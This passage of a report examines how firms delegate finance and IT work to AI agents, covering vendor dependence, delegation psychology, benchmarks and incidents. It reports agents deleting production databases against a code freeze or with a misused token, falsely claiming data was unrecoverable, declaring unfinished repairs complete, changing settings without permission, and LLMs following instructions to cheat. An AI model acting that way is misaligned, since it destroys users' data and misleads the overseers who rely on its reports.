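More than half of those important systems now come from outside suppliers. A bank that buys an agent to process invoices hands some authority to the agent and some to the company that made it. The vendor chooses the underlying model, writes instructions that the bank may never see, sets the default rules for approval and decides what the logs record. It can change any of these in an update. If a new version treats a partial delivery as a complete one, the way the bank pays its suppliers changes without anyone at the bank deciding it should. Staff can still switch the agent off, but they have to notice the problem first.

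Many firms would struggle to notice when a vendor's AI system makes a mistake. Wraight reports that only 24% of firms claimed to know their third-party AI systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A contract can settle who pays after a failure, but it won't help a clerk spot an error such as a misread delivery note. When the regulators asked what firms found difficult about governance, 54% chose applying their usual model checks to vendor-supplied models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence.

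In the 2024 edition, this dependence was strongest in human resources, where third parties supplied 65% of AI use cases, followed by risk and compliance at 64% and operations and IT at 56%. The high share in risk and compliance is awkward because staff there are supposed to check the rest of the firm. Firms also expected growing risk from embedded or "hidden" models, which are built into other products and can arrive with a routine software upgrade.

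Two banks with different AI vendors may depend on the same data centres, because vendors have their own suppliers and the three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the survey, 40% of firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to within one to three years. British authorities have begun to oversee four large cloud providers directly, though firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

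The trade body techUK, whose members include technology suppliers, argues that British finance can be "sovereign" without owning its technology, as long as it has capability, control and choice. This is reasonable, since few banks could build a leading AI model, and a specialist vendor may well secure an agent better than a small bank's own staff. But control requires knowing how a system behaves, and about three-quarters of firms say they lack deep knowledge of the systems they buy.

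The problem extends beyond Britain. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey that included financial authorities and describes AI as becoming central to the global financial system. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises what appears to be the same survey and reports significant, unresolved friction between financial firms and vendors over accountability. Under established regulatory standards, the firm remains liable even when it delegates work to a system it can't fully inspect.

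### What one developer's logs show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed records of what agents do. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products and workflows. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify each call and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

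Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Finance, customer service, sales and several other fields each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting calls probably exaggerates the difference, because a programming job can take hundreds of them to edit files and run tests, whereas an agent might pay an invoice in five. Still, software's large share fits the regulators' finding that coding agents are among the most common in finance.

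People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved. They therefore treat 73% as an upper bound, which leaves at least 27% of calls with no visible human involvement, although some customers may review the results later, outside Anthropic's view. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 tool calls in the sample. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, but an irreversible action could also be deleting a database.

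People were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give the AI more independence, may also give it more of the complex tasks.

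Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

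The interruptions are limited evidence of careful monitoring. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Programming is also unusually easy to monitor, since a developer can test code before releasing it. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort, so a treasurer who copied these developers' habits would be taking a bigger risk.

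Product design influences how much users delegate. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the AI's autonomy higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products for 26 of 31 types of output. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The difference persisted among sessions that used the same model, so the product probably mattered more than the model. A company that switches its staff from a chat window to an agent product may delegate much more without changing its AI policy.

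Anthropic's figures for business use are harder to interpret as a trend. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses through its API as automation, meaning the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the AI, compared with about 50% on its chat service. In its March economic report, Anthropic (2026) said the API's automation share had dropped sharply by February 2026. But the mix of work in the sample had also changed, because Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the traffic and it splits a programming job into many small requests. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that businesses took work back.

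The March report also found that two kinds of API work had at least doubled their shares in three months: sales outreach, and automated trading and market operations. The growth in the second doesn't necessarily contradict the regulators' finding that few firms plan to let agents trade, because the category includes watching markets, proposing investments and briefing traders, none of which requires permission to trade. Some of the users may be hobbyists who don't work for financial firms. Anthropic's June report noted that quantitative trading is among the Claude Code activities that increase most at weekends, when banks are closed. Anthropic also can't tell whether the trades its models order take place.

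The same problem affects the security data. The cluster of activity with the highest average risk involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes many such cases were tests. An outsider can't use these logs to work out how much defensive security work companies have delegated. The logs also don't cover agents built on other developers' models, and contain little information about the wider systems in which customers place Claude. The autonomy study ended in early 2026, and companies have had most of a year of newer models since then.

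### Beyond finance

Surveys of the wider economy find that many companies use AI but few have noticed much effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

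This is hard to reconcile with the estimate by CEOs in IBM's survey that AI makes a quarter of operational decisions without human intervention. If AI had recently taken over that much work from people, more than one executive in ten should have seen some effect on jobs or productivity. One explanation is that ordinary software had taken over many of the decisions the CEOs counted, such as price updates, years earlier. Another is that large companies, where CEOs see AI used most, are not typical.

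Official figures suggest that AI adoption depends heavily on company size. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. The regulators' figure for financial firms, a few months earlier, was 75%. Adoption among larger firms was more than double the rate among smaller ones, and a three-person mortgage broker is much less likely than a bank to fill in a regulator's voluntary questionnaire. The finding that 80% of firms use agents therefore applies to a fairly select group of financial companies and shouldn't be generalised to British business as a whole.

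### How most firms can use agents while almost none give them broad autonomy

A hypothetical bank has forty AI agents. Twenty-eight draft code, summarise meetings and search documents. Ten reset passwords, close duplicate security alerts and file invoices under fixed rules. The last two prepare refunds, and a member of staff must approve any above £100.

In the regulators' survey, this bank would count among the 80% of firms with agents, the 46% whose agents act within predefined rules and the 22% whose agents need approval for certain actions. It would not count among the 2%, because none of its agents has a broad remit. Even thousands of narrow, unsupervised actions would not put it in the 2%, though a single agent would have been enough to put it in the 80%.

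If the bank's ten rule-bound agents each take 300 actions a day, together they take 3,000 that nobody approves individually. Nearly all of them will be harmless and easy to undo. But the rules permit password resets, and one of those actions could reset the finance director's password at someone else's request.

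## Why are leaders willing to delegate?

Executives tend to say they delegate work to AI because skilled staff are scarce, software is cheaper and faster, or competitors are already doing it. Experiments on delegation suggest other motives that executives are less likely to mention in surveys, such as avoiding blame for a bad outcome.

### Staff shortages, cost, speed and competitors

In Kaspersky's 2023 survey, 40% of executives planned to use generative AI to cover critical skills shortages. This is weak evidence about motive, since such plans don't show that the shortages made anyone more willing to delegate. Kaspersky did not specify which skills were missing. It put the cost of filling Britain's vacancies in the first half of 2023 at £1.3 billion, but that estimate covers every occupation and is three years old, so it is a poor guide to the supply of security analysts or accountants.

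A shortage of skilled staff also makes delegation riskier, because a company that can't hire an experienced accountant lacks the person most likely to notice that an agent has posted a payment to the wrong account. Routine work is easier to hand over, and half of the executives Kaspersky surveyed planned to automate their employees' mundane tasks.

Kaspersky argued that price, uncertain returns and retraining usually hold back new technology, and that these barriers are much lower for generative AI. That was plausible for a chatbot subscription, but an agent that pays suppliers also needs connections to the accounts, spending limits and someone to watch it, so its purchase price can be a small part of its cost. Wheeler and colleagues found some evidence that savings motivate people. Respondents who expected an agent to save them money were keener to automate the task, but they were ordinary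 users judging hypothetical scenarios.

The evidence on speed comes mostly from users' own estimates. In a survey by TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software, IT professionals reported saving an average of 16 hours a month with AI, about a tenth of a full-time job (ITPro, *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*). Yet most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Staff may spend the saved hours checking the AI's output, or on work that doesn't show up in the company's results. Security teams have a further reason to want speed, because attackers automate too.

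Fear of falling behind has the least evidence of the four explanations. Of the executives Kaspersky surveyed, 95% regularly discussed how to get more value from generative AI, while far fewer had discussed rules for it. Either competitive pressure or curiosity could explain that difference.

### Replacing someone else's judgement

The best-known experiments on trust in algorithms found people reluctant to rely on them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play an admissions officer and predict how well past MBA students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 practice forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

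The model's forecasts were better than the participants' own, and relying on them would have earned participants an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's practice forecasts saw the model do better. Even those participants were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

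Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave participants identical advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. When predicting the chart positions of pop songs, participants moved 37% of the way towards the algorithm's advice but only 21% of the way towards other people's. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

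Executives seldom delegate their own work. A chief executive who automates the security team is replacing other people's judgement, and may never see the errors that put Dietvorst's participants off. In the TeamViewer survey, more than six in ten executives would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, compared with four in ten IT decision makers and three in ten in the UK. The IT staff may be defending their own judgement, or they may have seen more failures. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, and ITPro does not report which decisions respondents meant.

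Two large reviews help to reconcile the experiments. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. The average preference for AI in those cases was 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases, people preferred humans by an average of 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) contrasts forecasting share prices, where people readily turn to AI, with diagnosing skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor even if the AI is more accurate. Much IT and finance work, such as matching invoices, is impersonal in the same way as forecasting share prices.

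The preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so executives may delegate less than they tell pollsters they would. Aversion to AI may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from two decades of consumer research and found that average aversion had fallen close to zero in the most recent years. Aversion was also weaker in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety.

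Experience doesn't always put people off, either. The Claude Code users described in the previous section must have seen plenty of errors, yet they approved more of the agent's work automatically as they gained experience. They could also interrupt and correct the agent, which fits a later finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that decision-makers are more likely to use a model if they have some control over it (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*). A vendor could therefore win over a hesitant finance director by adding an approval button, even if nobody ever uses it to refuse a payment.

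### Shifting the blame

Delegation can also protect the person who delegates from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four for real money. The first player could choose a fair split of 20 points, with five for each player, or an unfair one that gave nine each to the first and second players and one each to the two receivers. The first player could also delegate the choice to the second, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the others.

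In one version of the game, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
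| The first player, in the die version | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by 69%, and delegating to a die reduced it by 36%. Players understood this advantage, as 56% delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when receivers could not punish anyone. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

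Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose a share *a* of first players choose unfairly themselves, a share *d* delegate, and a share *b* of second players then choose unfairly. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is

*p* = *a* + *db*.

Delegation changes that probability to *b*, and the second player's unfair choice raises it to 1. If *b* is greater than *p*, the first player's share of the blame is therefore

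(*b* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

In the experiment, *a* was 17%, *d* was 56% and *b* was 40%, so *p* was about 39% and the first player's share of the blame was only about 2%. The receivers, who had to guess how others would behave, were harsher on the first player. About a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from the one who had delegated. If 80% of second players had chosen unfairly, the formula would give the first player nearly half the blame. By the same logic, an executive should find it harder to escape blame after handing work to a system with a known record of failure than to one that had seemed as good as the staff.

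Like the die, an AI agent can't be punished, but people can usually blame its vendor. It might therefore shift more blame than a die and less than a person, though the experiment did not test this. Companies already pay people to absorb blame. Bartling and Fischbacher cite a turnaround consultancy, the McShane Group, which advertised that an interim executive could take unpopular decisions and then leave, so that permanent leaders would start untainted.

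None of this shows that an executive has bought an AI system to avoid blame. The players also profited at other people's expense, which differs from approving an agent that makes a mistake. A regulator may still hold the company liable, whatever its customers think.

### Asking for a result without specifying the method

A manager who sets a goal doesn't have to specify the method. A finance director can tell an AI agent to improve cash flow without telling it to pay suppliers late. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of vagueness. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

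When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple program. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote a rule for each possible roll, about 50% among those who chose example reports to train the program, and only about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The drop from 95% to 75% is better evidence of deliberate cheating, because those participants had to enter the false numbers themselves.

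The second experiment made delegation optional. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the method let them stay vague, but about half delegated whichever method they had. Vagueness did change what people asked for, so the experiment is better evidence that vagueness is a danger once leaders have delegated than that it leads them to delegate.

Written instructions, which are closer to how people direct today's agents, led to less cheating than the dial. People asked for some dishonesty in about a quarter of their instructions, and in the die-roll task they asked for no more from an AI than from a human. In another experiment, participants reported income that was taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended an AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

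The larger difference was in obedience. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. These models are several generations old, so current ones may behave quite differently. But a company that replaces a clerk with an AI agent still loses someone who might have refused to hide an invoice.

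### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Executives differ from these participants in ways that could push the results in either direction. Dietvorst's laboratory participants were in their early twenties on average, and the Americans in the die-roll experiment could earn at most 60 cents from their reports. An executive risks a career, and has lawyers, auditors and colleagues who may object. Bartling and Fischbacher's players were anonymous and changed groups every round, whereas a board knows who chose the system and can remember it for years. But a board can also punish executives, and the threat of punishment made delegation attractive in their experiment.

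Professional experience doesn't necessarily correct these tendencies. Logg and colleagues found that people who make forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Executives may not be as cautious, since they may be delegating work they have never done rather than defending a skill of their own, as a forecaster who ignores an algorithm is.

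The survey evidence suggests that overconfidence is the more likely problem among executives. According to ITPro, half of the C-level executives in the TeamViewer survey would bet a week's or a month's pay on their organisation's ability to manage AI risks. They also expected AI to increase revenue by an average of 270% in the coming year, though a few extreme answers could have produced that figure. ITPro also cites research by the software company Pegasystems in which almost all business leaders claimed a good understanding of AI, but two-thirds could not identify an accurate description of generative AI. However, people can exaggerate their confidence in a survey without consequence, and none of these answers shows that confident executives delegate more or choose worse systems.

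### The cost of refusing

Managers usually delegate for practical reasons, because someone else has more time, better information or more suitable skills. Bartling and Fischbacher removed these reasons from their experiment to isolate the role of blame. A finance director who gives invoice matching to a cheaper and more accurate system is doing their job. A director who keeps that work with people to avoid criticism can be just as self-serving as one who delegates it.

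Refusing a better system leads to measurably more error. In a second forecasting task, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the human forecasts had nearly twice the error of the model's. They also cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than people. If a company can't fill a post, it may have to choose between using an imperfect agent and leaving a backlog unread.

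Those statistical models made one kind of prediction, which researchers could check against a known outcome. An agent that reconciles accounts or repairs servers performs many different actions, and its mistakes may surface months later or never. To justify delegation as ordinary management, leaders would have to compare the agent's results with those of the staff it would replace, on the same work, and include the cost of errors.

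## How well do AI systems handle IT operations and finance?

Human administrators far outperformed AI systems at database repair in DBA-Bench, a July 2026 test with 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases. The administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures beside its own test, in which agents did much better on a different set of repairs. In bookkeeping, one vendor has reported that AI models outperformed outsourced accountants. Most other tests have no human baseline, so they show how often an agent succeeds but not whether staff would have done better.

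### What an agent does when a service fails

Suppose customers of an online shop start seeing error pages. Monitoring software raises an alert, and a site reliability engineer (SRE), who keeps online services running, looks for the cause. The engineer reads logs, which list what each program did, and traces, which record the path of a single request from one program to the next. After finding a likely cause, the engineer tries a fix, such as restarting a program, restoring its previous version or correcting a setting, and then checks that customers can buy things again. An AI agent follows the same steps by issuing commands and reading the output.

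Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives an example diagnosis in which users of a demonstration online shop can't load its pages. The alerts show when the problem started, the logs and traces narrow it to traffic entering the front end, and a map of the system identifies the affected services. The configuration files reveal a network policy that blocks all the front end's ports. An agent with permission to make changes could delete that policy and then check whether a page loads. That check is easy to skip, because a restart can silence an alert for ten minutes without fixing the cause.

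### From one incident in seven to two in three

IBM researchers released *ITBench*, an early broad test of this work, in February 2025 (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Its 94 scenarios included reliability incidents modelled on failures in IBM's own products. Agents resolved 13.8% of the reliability incidents, 25.2% of the security compliance tasks and none of the "FinOps" tasks, though there were only two FinOps scenarios. These tasks involve controlling what a company spends on cloud computing, not accounting. In the published version, which has 102 scenarios, agents resolved 25.8% of the FinOps tasks and 11.4% of the reliability incidents.

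Scores have risen considerably since then. *SREGym* (2026) tests a specialist agent and two general coding agents on failures in live systems. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *SRE-Marathon* that the best results were 72.6% for finding the cause and 78.5% for repairing the fault. They object that such tests give the agent one fault at a time, in an otherwise healthy system, and tell it that an incident exists.

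Fu and colleagues set a stricter standard for repairs. They ran copies of business applications under continuous traffic, broke them in 20 ways and gave each agent an hour to make a repair. They then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held. They also checked that the agent had damaged no protected data and had changed only permitted settings. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% on average across all reasoning settings, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

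Agents usually found a correct action quickly, taking their first after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 55% of trials, but 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still draining. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it had kept adjusting settings after completing the repair. In another 595 trials, the agent made only part of the repair, and it declared the repair complete in 549 of them.

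Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, which uses more computing, raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3. The agent also changed settings without permission in 448 of the 1,948 failures, and in 51 of those it altered protected settings on the database server.

Real outages also overlap, so Tian and colleagues tested agents by injecting about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and activating the agent every two minutes. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating causes. A simple program that followed fixed rules and used no language model repaired the most faults in time, at 2.4%. Several agents left customers with worse service than if nobody had intervened.

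These conditions were deliberately harsher than a normal working hour. The researchers removed each fault after only four to twelve minutes and used cheap models on a budget of less than $8 a run. In easier runs, one basic agent resolved 16.7% of faults from start to finish when there were five and 6.7% when there were ten, but it resolved none in the full test. The runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

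Scores for diagnosis alone have risen steadily. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its version of ITBench in May 2026, the leading model scored 47%. By late November the leader had reached 56.2%, according to the company's *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the true causes, and it loses marks for each component it wrongly blames. Longer investigations did not lead to higher scores. At launch, one model averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while another averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

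| Source and test | What the agent had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, ITBench, February 2025 | Resolve a reliability incident | 13.8% |
| *SREGym*, May 2026 | Diagnose a single live fault; repair it | 72.6%; 78.5% |
| DBA-Bench, July 2026, cited by Fu and colleagues | Repair a database fault safely | 17.9% (people: 93.4%) |
| Tian and colleagues, SRE-Marathon, September 2026 | Repair overlapping faults within minutes | 2.4%, by a program with fixed rules |
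| Fu and colleagues, Incident-Arena, October 2026 | Make a lasting repair within set permissions | 64.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, ITBench-AA, November 2026 | Name every cause from saved records | 56.2% |

The differences between the rows show how much the result depends on what counts as a repair. They don't measure progress, because the rows cover different faults and models.

Routine service-desk work can be harder for AI agents than other office work. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) tests agents on office tasks that span several business systems and require following company policy. IT service management was among the hardest areas, where agents scored 28%, compared with 58% for email. The benchmark's tasks have several linked parts, whereas the help-desk jobs that companies hand over first, such as adding a user to a team, often have one.

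### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which sells software development tools. The agent deleted the application's live production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change anything. It then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and reported that the rollback had worked, in posts reproduced by LatestLY.

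The agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model generates such explanations on request, as it does any other text, so the phrase is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The false statement about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because a less persistent customer would have given up on recoverable data.

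The agent had the authority to run destructive commands on the live database without anyone's approval. The freeze was only a sentence in its instructions, and nothing in the system enforced it. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases was the most important limit, because an agent with credentials only for a test copy cannot alter customers' records even if it misreads its instructions.

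*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar deletions. In February 2026, an agent moving DataTalks.Club's systems to new infrastructure ran a command that deleted the production database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. In April, an agent working on a test system for PocketOS hit a login problem, found an overly powerful access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held both the live database and its backups. The provider again had its own copy. In all three cases, the instructions failed, and the data survived because the agent could not reach every copy.

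Kaya and colleagues then measured how much ordinary precautions help. They ran 22 scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, against four common databases. Each vendor's minimum recommended backup setup recovered all of the protected records. Restricted permissions helped less, because an account that isn't allowed to drop a table can usually still delete its rows. Administrators can't simply withdraw that right, because applications normally need to delete rows.

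### The Kiro outage and Amazon's reply

The second failure took a service offline but apparently destroyed no customer data. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a problem. Kiro's solution was to delete and recreate the system it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in The Stack.

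Amazon rejected this account. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI, and argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a single region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. In the Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

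The two accounts are mostly compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose it over other available actions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but that doesn't show how often an engineer would choose to while trying to repair a service that customers were using. According to The Decoder, Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its reply gives no error rates for work done with or without them.

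Kiro reportedly had the same access as an operator, and no second person had to approve a change to the live system. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so it evidently saw the lack of review as a gap, however it described the cause. Narrower permissions would also have helped, because the system would have refused the deletion command.

Older kinds of software also fail, sometimes on a larger scale. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. People also cause many failures. Tian and colleagues cite a 2022 study, from before companies used AI agents, in which faulty code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents at a large cloud service.

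### Closing the books

Staff close the books each month by completing that month's accounts and then locking them. They estimate costs they haven't been billed for yet, spread the cost of long-lived purchases over several years, and reconcile the accounts by matching each entry to the bank's records.

If the company expects to use the forty laptops from the earlier £18,400 invoice for three years, an accountant would record them as equipment and count about £511 as a cost each month. If an agent instead books the whole sum as office supplies in November, that month's profit will be almost £17,900 too low, and profit in each of the following 35 months will be about £511 too high. The bank reconciliation won't reveal the mistake, because the right amount went to the right supplier. Someone has to notice that the agent put the laptops in the wrong category.

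Penrose, an accounting technology company, tested whether AI models could keep a set of books over time. Its AccountingBench (2025) gave them a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their work with a certified accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The models had to build each month on their own earlier mistakes. But a steady error of 1% a month would compound to less than 13% over a year, so the models were getting worse over time.

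Those models are now old, but newer tests show the same contrast between single entries and a full close. In an April 2026 benchmark by the accounting software vendor DualEntry, models were over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and writing journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts. Their accuracy fell sharply on more complex work such as the month-end close, ERP News reported. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Finch* that agents still struggle with real spreadsheet-based finance workflows.

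*Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, from another vendor, Digits, compares how AI models, outsourced accountants and Digits' own product classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Independent accountants set the correct answers. The title's claim is plausible because classification is repetitive work with many past examples. But Digits sells the product it ranks first, and an outsourced bookkeeper who has never dealt with a business is easier to beat than someone who has kept its accounts for years.

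Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in a field study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, using AI improved senior accountants' performance more than that of junior staff. Senior accountants intervened when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept an answer at face value, even when the software had flagged it as uncertain.

There is less evidence on payments. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in early 2026 that the company was deploying agents to "pay and reconcile invoices", according to The Stack. Her remark shows that a very large company trusts agents with some of this work, but not how accurately they do it.

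### Fifty steps at 99%

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps correctly with probability

*p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fifty steps without an error about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives about 50% for 68 steps, the average length of a trial in Incident-Arena. To complete fifty steps without an error 99% of the time, an agent would need to be 99.98% reliable at each step, or make about one error in 5,000 steps.

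This calculation treats every error as final, which is too harsh. In finance a reconciliation can expose a wrong entry, and in IT a rollback can restore the earlier state. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of the errors and the agent then undoes the step and tries again, as often as necessary. The step ends correctly with probability

*p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*c*).

The table applies this to fifty steps that are each 99% reliable, assuming a second attempt is as reliable as the first and the check never rejects correct work.

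| Arrangement | Chance that all fifty steps end correctly |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60.5% |
| A check after each step catches half the errors | 77.7% |
| A check after each step catches 90% of errors | 95.1% |
| One check at the end catches 90% of faulty results, and the agent redoes the whole task | 93.9% |
| A check after each step catches 90% of errors, but five steps are irreversible | 90.9% |

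A single check at the end works nearly as well as fifty separate ones, but only if the agent can undo everything. Even then, it would have to repeat the whole job in about a third of cases. In the last row, the five irreversible steps add slightly more risk than the other forty-five combined. A finance director with limited staff time should therefore have people check those five before the money leaves, rather than all fifty.

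The value of *c* depends on where the check gets its information. An agent's own report is weak evidence, since agents declared the 549 unfinished repairs complete. Kaya and colleagues found a similar problem with small open models working on live databases. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns first. A bank statement is much better evidence because the bank compiles it independently of the agent.

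The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, and it can be wrong in either direction. In EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, the leading model passed 79% of individual checks but completed only 51% of whole tasks, because one failed check fails the task. Artificial Analysis describes a sample task with five checks. If every task had five and the errors were independent, the model would have completed 31%. Its errors apparently cluster, so it gets some tasks entirely right and makes several mistakes in others. In that case, the simple formula underestimates the number of error-free results.

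The formula is too optimistic for AccountingBench, because an error in March makes April's work harder. A check can also repeat the agent's mistakes, as when a second agent built on the same model misreads the same invoice. Such a check might catch 90% of random slips but almost none of the errors the two agents share.

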